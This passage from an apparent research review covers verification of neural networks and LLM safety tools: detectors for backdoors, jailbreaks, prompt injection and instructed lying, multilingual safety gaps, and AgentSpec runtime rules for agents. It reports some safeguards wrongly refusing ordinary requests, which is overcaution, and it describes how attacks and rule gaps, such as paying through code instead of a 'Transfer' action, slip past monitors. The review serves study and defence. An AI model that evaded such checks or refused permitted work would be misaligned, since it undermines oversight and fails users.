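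The test results are nevertheless very good. Zhang and Sun changed the protected attribute of each test record and counted how often the label stayed the same. They compared their method with ordinary training and three methods that give narrower guarantees. LCIFR certifies fairness near given inputs, U-DIF certifies it for distributions close to the data, and MILP limits how much the output can change. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of labels that stayed the same and the second is accuracy:

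| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary training | LCIFR | MILP | U-DIF | Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 96.4 / 83.3 | 100 / 83.1 | 94.7 / 83.1 | 99.7 / 83.2 | 100 / 83.2 |
| Bank, age | 84.2 / 89.0 | 99.9 / 88.5 | 96.9 / 88.0 | 100 / 87.9 | 100 / 88.5 |
| Credit, gender | 87.0 / 75.5 | 100 / 75.0 | 90.0 / 75.0 | 100 / 70.5 | 100 / 75.0 |
| Reoffending, race | 90.1 / 72.5 | 100 / 66.4 | 95.7 / 56.0 | 100 / 55.4 | 100 / 67.8 |
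| Health, gender | 64.1 / 80.7 | 99.1 / 80.9 | 96.6 / 70.1 | 100 / 68.9 | 100 / 80.7 |
| Bar exam, gender | 25.6 / 84.4 | 51.1 / 84.4 | 98.6 / 75.7 | 90.4 / 84.0 | 100 / 84.4 |

Zhang and Sun tested nine combinations of dataset and attribute, and their networks were on average 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. Most of this loss came from the data on reoffending. On the census data, 100 rounds of training took 122 seconds, 2 per cent longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds. These times cover training alone, and verifying the starting network took another 38 minutes. The method also worked on a census network with about 8.4 million parameters, far larger than any network Fairify or PyFair has verified.

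But changing the attribute in test records does not prove that a network is fair. For the trained networks, Zhang and Sun report this test and rely on their theorem for the rest. They consider further verification unnecessary, although running Fairify on even one trained network would have been a useful check. They also say that, to their knowledge, their method is the first to achieve individual fairness over all inputs with a formal guarantee. This may not be right, because Huang and colleagues cite an earlier system, CertiFair (2023), whose paper has "certified global fairness" in its title.

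### Would deleting the attribute do as well?

Removing gender from the data before training is a much simpler way to get the same guarantee. Zhang and Sun do not test this alternative, and the argument here comes from their definition, not from a published criticism. If f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x and every pair of protected values, then the output depends on x alone. A network without the protected attribute could therefore compute any function that satisfies the definition, and it would not need a verifier, randomised response or an assumption about small updates.

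Deleting the attribute might reduce accuracy, but the results suggest the loss would be small. In the bar exam data, changing gender altered about three-quarters of the ordinary network's predictions, yet that network was only 0.01 percentage points more accurate than Zhang and Sun's. Without a comparison to a network trained on the other features alone, it isn't clear what their method adds.

Neither approach ensures group fairness, since men and women may still differ in the other features. Zhang and Sun write that correlations between protected and other features make individual fairness hard to enforce, and they treat certified group fairness as a different problem. They do not report how often their networks decide in favour of each group. A bank with one of their certificates would still have to compare approval rates between groups.

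### Proving that a flipped bit does no harm

Verification can also cover physical attacks on the computer that runs a network. Many small devices use quantised networks, which store each weight as a short whole number to save memory. An attacker who repeatedly reads neighbouring rows of a memory chip can sometimes flip a stored bit. Flipping the first bit of an eight-bit weight can change it from 85 to −43.

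In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), Yedi Zhang, Huang and colleagues, including Jun Sun, check whether a bit-flip attack can change a network's result. The check covers every input in a stated region and every way of flipping up to a set number of bits in any one parameter. QEBVerif, a 2023 tool from some of the same researchers, instead bounds how far quantisation itself can change a network's output.

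Their tool, BFAVerifier, works in two stages. The first replaces the attacked weight with the range of values it could take. For example, a four-bit weight of −1 can become 7, −5, −3 or −2 after one flip. BFAVerifier treats the negative values as a continuous range from −5 to −2, calculates upper and lower limits for each later neuron, and checks whether the label could change. The range includes −4, which no single flip can produce, so the check can fail even when the network is safe. When the check fails, BFAVerifier splits the range and tries again.

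If this still fails, the second stage expresses the network and the possible attacks as an exact set of equations and inequalities for a solver, which gives a definite answer if it finishes. The first stage, which checks ranges, took about 15 hours of processor time on the eight-bit networks, compared with 488 hours for checking each attack separately.

BFAVerifier settled all 2,160 tasks on 12 small networks that read handwritten digits. In one set of 120 tasks, with a single flipped bit and no change to the image, it proved 51 safe and found a successful attack in 69. At least 99 per cent of the weights in these networks were safe to flip, but an attacker needs only one unsafe weight. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it proved 14 of 165 tasks, falsified 133 and ran out of time on 18.

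The largest networks in the experiments have 5,120 hidden neurons, but for those networks Yedi Zhang and colleagues report first-stage results on a sample of the parameters. On a network with 500 hidden neurons, the two stages together settled 306 of 360 tasks and ran out of time on the rest.

### A limit on robust accuracy

Faster solvers would help with most of these problems, but robustness has a limit that does not depend on computing power. Ruihan Zhang and Sun (2024) study certified robust accuracy in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. This is the share of inputs that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove that no small change alters the label.

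They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a problem. If 80 of 100 applicants with identical records repay their loans and 20 default, even the best classifier gets 20 wrong.

Requiring robustness causes a further loss of accuracy near the boundary between two labels. Suppose that applicants' savings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that everyone with more than 5 repays and everyone else defaults. A classifier can label every applicant correctly, so the Bayes error is zero. Suppose the label must also stay the same when savings change by up to 0.5. A classifier that switches labels at 5 fails this requirement for applicants with savings between 4.5 and 5.5, who make up 10 per cent of the total. Moving the switching point makes other applicants fail instead, so no classifier can exceed 90 per cent certified robust accuracy.

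Zhang and Sun generalise this by spreading each example's label over all the inputs within the permitted change. They prove that the resulting mixture of labels has a Bayes error at least as high as that of the original data. To get an upper limit on certified robust accuracy, they subtract from 100 per cent the share of inputs too close to a boundary and the share of unavoidable errors elsewhere.

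They tested the limit on Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. Its Bayes error is 8.54 per cent, so no classifier can be more than 91.46 per cent accurate. Ordinary training reached 91.23 per cent. When each coordinate can change by up to 0.15, the calculated limit on certified robust accuracy is 85.72 per cent. A network trained for robustness reached 84.24 per cent, so better training could add at most another 1.5 points.

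For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Zhang and Sun calculated an upper limit of 67.49 per cent on certified accuracy when each colour value may change by up to 2/255. The best certified result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84 per cent. The limit is uncertain because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so they had to estimate it from the dataset. They acknowledge that the true limit would be higher if, as some researchers believe, the classes in real image datasets are well separated. But they point out that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images.

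One way to relax the limit is to require only probabilistic robustness, which means the label stays the same for most small changes to the input rather than all of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) proves that the Bayes error still limits probabilistic robustness, but only as much as it would limit full robustness to much smaller changes.

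## Do these methods carry over to language models and agents?

The verifiers described so far work on classifiers with at most a few thousand neurons. Language models have billions of weights, and the tools Sun's group has built for them provide no comparable guarantee.

Sun leads "Causality-Aided Systematic Safeguarding of Large Models", a project funded by Singapore's Digital Trust Centre. According to Singapore Management University's *External Research Grants*, its premise is that existing defences have no lasting effect because they are "treating the symptoms rather than fixing the causes". The project covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and backdoors.

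By that standard, most of the group's tools also treat symptoms. Of five published between 2024 and 2026, only CROW changes the model. The other four leave the fault in place and try to catch its effects.

### How LLMScan detects misbehaviour

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, a long list of numbers. The last layer scores every token that could come next.

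CARE estimated the causal effect of single neurons, but one neuron in a language model usually has little influence on the response. In *LLMScan*, Mengdi Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024) therefore intervene on whole tokens and layers:

1. Replace one token of the prompt with a dash, and measure how far the model's attention scores move. These scores determine how much each token draws on the others. Repeat for every token.
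2. Skip one layer, and subtract the new score of the first output token from the original score. Repeat for every layer.
3. Reduce the token effects to five statistics, such as their mean and range, because prompts differ in length.
4. Give the five statistics to one small classifier and the layer effects to another, and average the two results.

If the first token scores 12 with every layer in place and 9 without layer 10, layer 10 has an effect of 3. Together, the effects form a "causal map" of the response. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the classifiers receive 37 numbers in all.

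When Llama-2-7B correctly named Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, a few layers had much larger effects than the rest. When the prompt told it to lie and it answered "Paris", many layers had similar effects. Llama-3.1, however, had a few dominant layers even when it lied.

Mengdi Zhang and colleagues tested LLMScan on 56 benchmarks, which combine 14 datasets with four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained the classifiers on 70 per cent of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The average AUC was above 0.98. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random case of misbehaviour a higher score than a random normal case, so guessing would get 0.5. The averages below come from their results for each benchmark:

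| Misbehaviour | Benchmarks | LLMScan's average accuracy | LLMScan's lowest accuracy | Comparison method's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 20 | 94% | 83% | 91% |
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Toxic replies | 4 | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Backdoors | 20 | 93% | 87% | 44% |

LLMScan's large lead on backdoors is partly due to the method it was compared with, which deletes suspicious words from a prompt. That method's figure is the share of attacks it stopped, not the share of prompts it classified correctly. On jailbreaks, the comparison method was more accurate than LLMScan on seven of the 12 benchmarks, but its accuracy fell to 70 per cent on one.

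The results for lies are weaker evidence than they look, because a detector could do well on this test just by recognising that the prompt asks for a lie. Mengdi Zhang and colleagues produced the lies by adding an instruction such as "Answer the following question with a lie", which the truthful prompts did not contain. Such a detector might miss a model that deceives its user without being told to, which is the more worrying case. The toxic replies also came from prompts that asked for them.

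LLMScan also needs labelled examples of each kind of misbehaviour. For backdoors, these were prompts with and without the trigger, but an organisation that adopts someone else's model doesn't know the trigger. The method is also slow. It reruns the model once for each token and once for each layer, so a 50-token prompt on a 32-layer model needs 82 extra runs.

### Removing a backdoor, or watching for it

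*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to fixing a cause. It relies on the observation that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, while a backdoor trigger causes abrupt jumps. The method retrains the model on 100 clean examples, slightly distorting each input to make the changes between layers more abrupt and penalising the model for them. This takes less than four minutes on one graphics processor and requires no knowledge of the trigger. On Llama-2-7B, the average success of five attacks that bias the model's opinions fell from 33.15 to 0.52 per cent. On Llama-2-13B, the average success of five attacks that make the model refuse requests fell from 90.12 to 7 per cent. Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently reduces success below 5 per cent, but one of these attacks still worked 25 per cent of the time. In another case, the rate was 19.63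 per cent until they increased the penalty. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the success rate, and so wouldn't know that the penalty was too low.

The group has since criticised both tools. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) object that LLMScan needs training examples of each attack and takes seconds per prompt. They also report that models treated with CROW often produce incoherent text.

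Their new method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), uses the same observation about jumps between layers but leaves the weights alone. It first records how hidden states change between layers on 200 clean prompts. For each new prompt, it then calculates at every layer

s = ‖(δ − μ) / σ‖,

where δ is the change in the last token's hidden state from one layer to the next, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that change on the clean prompts. Dividing by σ gives more weight to numbers that are usually steady. A shift of 0.5 counts as 5 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only as 0.5 if it is 1. LCF combines the layers' scores, allowing for layers that tend to deviate together. If the total is above a threshold, the system returns a safe standard message instead of the model's answer.

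Min and colleagues tested LCF on 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor attack. LCF reduced the attacks' average success rate to between 0.7 and 4.2 per cent on the four models. These averages exclude two combinations in which the model showed the backdoor behaviour even without a trigger. About 77 per cent of attacks on those two still succeeded. Including them raises the average from 4.2 to 9.4 per cent on one model and from 1.3 to 6.8 per cent on another.

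LCF also detects attacks other than backdoors. It caught 62 to 100 per cent of jailbreaks, depending on the model and technique. It also caught every text-based prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or other content that the model processes. LLMScan separated jailbreaks from normal prompts more reliably than LCF did, with an AUC 0.03 to 0.16 higher, but it needed 65 to 113 times as much computation per prompt.

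The main problem with LCF is false alarms. In the backdoor tests, it blocked 12.5 to 15.7 per cent of clean prompts, depending on the model. At those rates, a company receiving 1,000 ordinary requests a day would wrongly refuse at least 125 of them, and might stop only one attack. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

### The same question in 74 languages

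The group's fairness work also has a counterpart for language models. ADF changed an applicant's gender and checked whether the decision changed. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) translate a question and check whether the answer changes. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. A tester who doesn't know sin(x) can still check that sin(−x) = −sin(x). Similarly, a tester who doesn't know the answer to a question can still check that the model's answers to the original and its translation have the same meaning.

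Dong and colleagues translated 30 harmful requests and 30 ordinary questions into 74 languages and gave them to GPT-3.5, Gemini-pro, Llama2-13B and Gemma-7B. They read all 8,880 responses to the harmful requests and labelled each one safe, harmful or invalid.

In English, French, Russian and Spanish, 5 of 480 responses (1.04 per cent) were harmful, compared with 133 of 480 (27.7 per cent) in Bengali, Georgian, Nepali and Maithili. Dong and colleagues picked these languages after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gap a little, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

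The models also differed greatly. Averaged over all languages, Gemini-pro gave harmful responses to 0.63 per cent of the requests and Gemma-7B to 27.43 per cent, although Google built both from the same research. Gemini-pro used separate filtering models, which rejected about 31 per cent of the requests that Gemma-7B answered and Gemini-pro did not.

For ordinary questions, Dong and colleagues measured quality with the F1-score, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. The scores averaged 0.149 in English, Danish, Czech and Slovenian, and 0.034 in Kannada, Southern Pashto, Tajik and Telugu. The F1-score is a rough measure because it penalises extra detail. Gemma-7B correctly named the two atomic bombs dropped on Japan in both English and Russian, but its English answer had lower precision because it also gave the dates. The team translated every answer into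 English before scoring it, so some of the gap between languages may come from translation errors.

Their remedy, LDFighter, has the model answer each question in several languages:

1. Translate the question into a few languages in which the model does well, and collect an answer in each.
2. Translate the answers into English.
3. If any answer is a refusal on safety grounds, discard the answers that are not.
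4. Return the remaining answer that is most similar to the others, translated back if necessary.

With three languages, the rate of harmful responses fell to zero for three of the models and to 3.33 per cent for Gemma-7B. LDFighter also helped against jailbreaks written in English. Dong and colleagues tested it on 200 prompts from two jailbreak techniques, all of which had worked on Llama2-7B. With ten languages, 3 per cent of the prompts from one technique and 10 per cent from the other still worked. LDFighter is slow, taking 5 to 12 seconds per question even with one language, depending on the model. It also wrongly refused 3.33 per cent of ordinary questions on Gemma-7B and 6.67 per cent on Llama2-13B.

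For GPT-3.5 and Gemini-pro, answer quality was highest when LDFighter used English alone, so the voting did not improve quality beyond what translating the question into English achieved. With or without the voting, the model remains as weak in Bengali as before, so LDFighter does not fix the cause of the problem.

All four models were current when Dong, Sun and colleagues (2024) released a first version of the study, but their developers have since replaced them, so the sizes of the gaps may be out of date. The problem has not disappeared, though. *Uncovering Inequalities in New Knowledge Learning* (2025), a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports that language models resist false or misleading information better in languages with more training data.

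### AgentSpec: written rules for agents

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running code, sending emails or moving money. It can do damage before anyone has read its output, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does no harm until someone uses it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) applies runtime enforcement to this problem by checking an agent's actions against written rules while it runs and stopping or changing those that break them.

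Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must all be true) and an enforcement action. Wang and colleagues give this example for an agent that can make payments, in which "!" means "not":

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. AgentSpec intercepts the planned transfer before any money moves and runs a short function that checks whether the recipient is a family member. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes ahead. If the agent has picked a new colleague also called Bob, AgentSpec pauses the transfer and lets it proceed only if the user approves. Other rules can stop the agent outright, carry out a different action or ask the language model to reconsider its plan.

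Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, at first with rules that people had written.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec's rules by giving a programming agent 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe programs. This figure holds if one leaves out 58 of the missed programs, in two categories, that turned out not to contain the fault being tested. Of the other 31 programs that the rules missed, 22 had side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run. Reviewers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

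In ten categories of dangerous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, a household robot agent carried out as many as 79 per cent of the tasks in a category without AgentSpec and none with it. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent with AgentSpec. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, prevented 96 dangerous tasks.

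In tests on self-driving software, AgentSpec prevented violations in every run of eight scenarios in which the software had broken a traffic law, caused a collision or got stuck. But both the scenarios and the rules came from FixDrive, an earlier tool from Sun's group, so the result shows that AgentSpec can enforce known remedies but is little evidence of how it would do in a new situation.

Enforcing the rules adds almost no delay. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Checking its conditions took 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose tasks lasted about 10 seconds, and 2.83 milliseconds for the programming agent, whose tasks lasted about 25 seconds. These figures leave out the time a person takes to approve an action, which could be much longer.

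### Can a language model write the rules?

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's language model o1 write them. Its rules caught 87.26 per cent of risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

The result for the robot is less clear. Wang and colleagues report a precision (the share of blocked actions that were dangerous) of 95.56 per cent and a recall (the share of dangerous actions that the rules blocked) of 70.96 per cent. But they also write that the rules stopped 95.56 per cent of the dangerous cases, which would make that figure the recall. If they used the terms in the usual way, the rules missed almost three in ten dangerous actions.

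Some of the rules o1 wrote were too narrow, and others were too broad. A rule to protect sensitive files covered only the files in the examples o1 had received. Another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. A rule against unsafe pouring banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant. For cars, o1 wrote a rule that braked suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, while the human-written rule adjusted the car's following and stopping distances.

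### What a rule cannot see

The main objection to AgentSpec is that a rule stops only what its author anticipated and its check can observe. The payment rule reacts to an action called "Transfer", so it would not apply if the agent paid someone by running a program instead. The rule also relies on a correct list of family members, and AgentSpec cannot detect errors in that list.

Wang and colleagues accept part of this. One of their rules inspects a program's source code to check whether it fetches content from unapproved websites. They say that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate, but consider the simpler check good enough as a first safeguard. For the mistakes in o1's rules, they recommend stating the requirements more precisely. Neither a more accurate check nor more precise requirements would help with a danger that nobody has thought of.

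Later work tries to make the checks more flexible. *SafeClaw-R* (2026) describes a system for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users can extend with new skills. The system places enforcement agents between the assistant's plans and its actions, and includes a systematic process for deriving and refining safety policies. On 2,000 test cases with Google Workspace, it was 95.2 per cent accurate, compared with 61.6 per cent for rules that match fixed text patterns. The difference was especially clear for requests in everyday language and for attempts to trick the assistant. The system made no mistakes on 2,020 code execution cases.

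These figures show how badly simple patterns can perform on ordinary language, but not that SafeClaw-R is better than AgentSpec, whose checks can do more than match text. A more flexible judge is also harder to predict. Wang and colleagues criticise safeguards that rely on a language model because people can't easily interpret their decisions and attackers may be able to manipulate them. This criticism also applies to enforcement agents if they use a language model to decide.

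### Do trustworthy agents need formal methods?

Sun also co-authored a position paper that Yedi Zhang, Cai and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Sun lists it as *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*.

AgentSpec shows why combining language models with formal rules is attractive. A language model can work out what a user means by a casual request to send Bob some money, which would be very hard to capture in formal rules, but it cannot by itself guarantee that the agent asks before paying a stranger, as a rule can. AgentSpec is only a partial example because, although Wang and colleagues define exactly when a rule applies, the checks are ordinary Python functions that nobody has proved correct.

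The strongest counterargument is that, as with loan decisions, nobody can write a complete specification (an exact statement of what the system must do) for most of what people ask agents to do. A language model could help write one, but its mistakes would become part of the specification. For example, one of o1's driving rules was supposed to keep the car below 30 kilometres per hour in fog or rain, but it applied only in the fast lane. A car proven to always obey this rule could still speed in every other lane.

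A partial specification can still be useful. For example, the rule "Never pay a stranger without asking" is short enough for a person to check, and it covers an action that may be impossible to undo. The case for formal methods is therefore much stronger for a few dangerous actions than for everything an agent does. Even for those actions, formal methods may not be required, since a bank could get much of the same protection by not letting the agent make payments at all.
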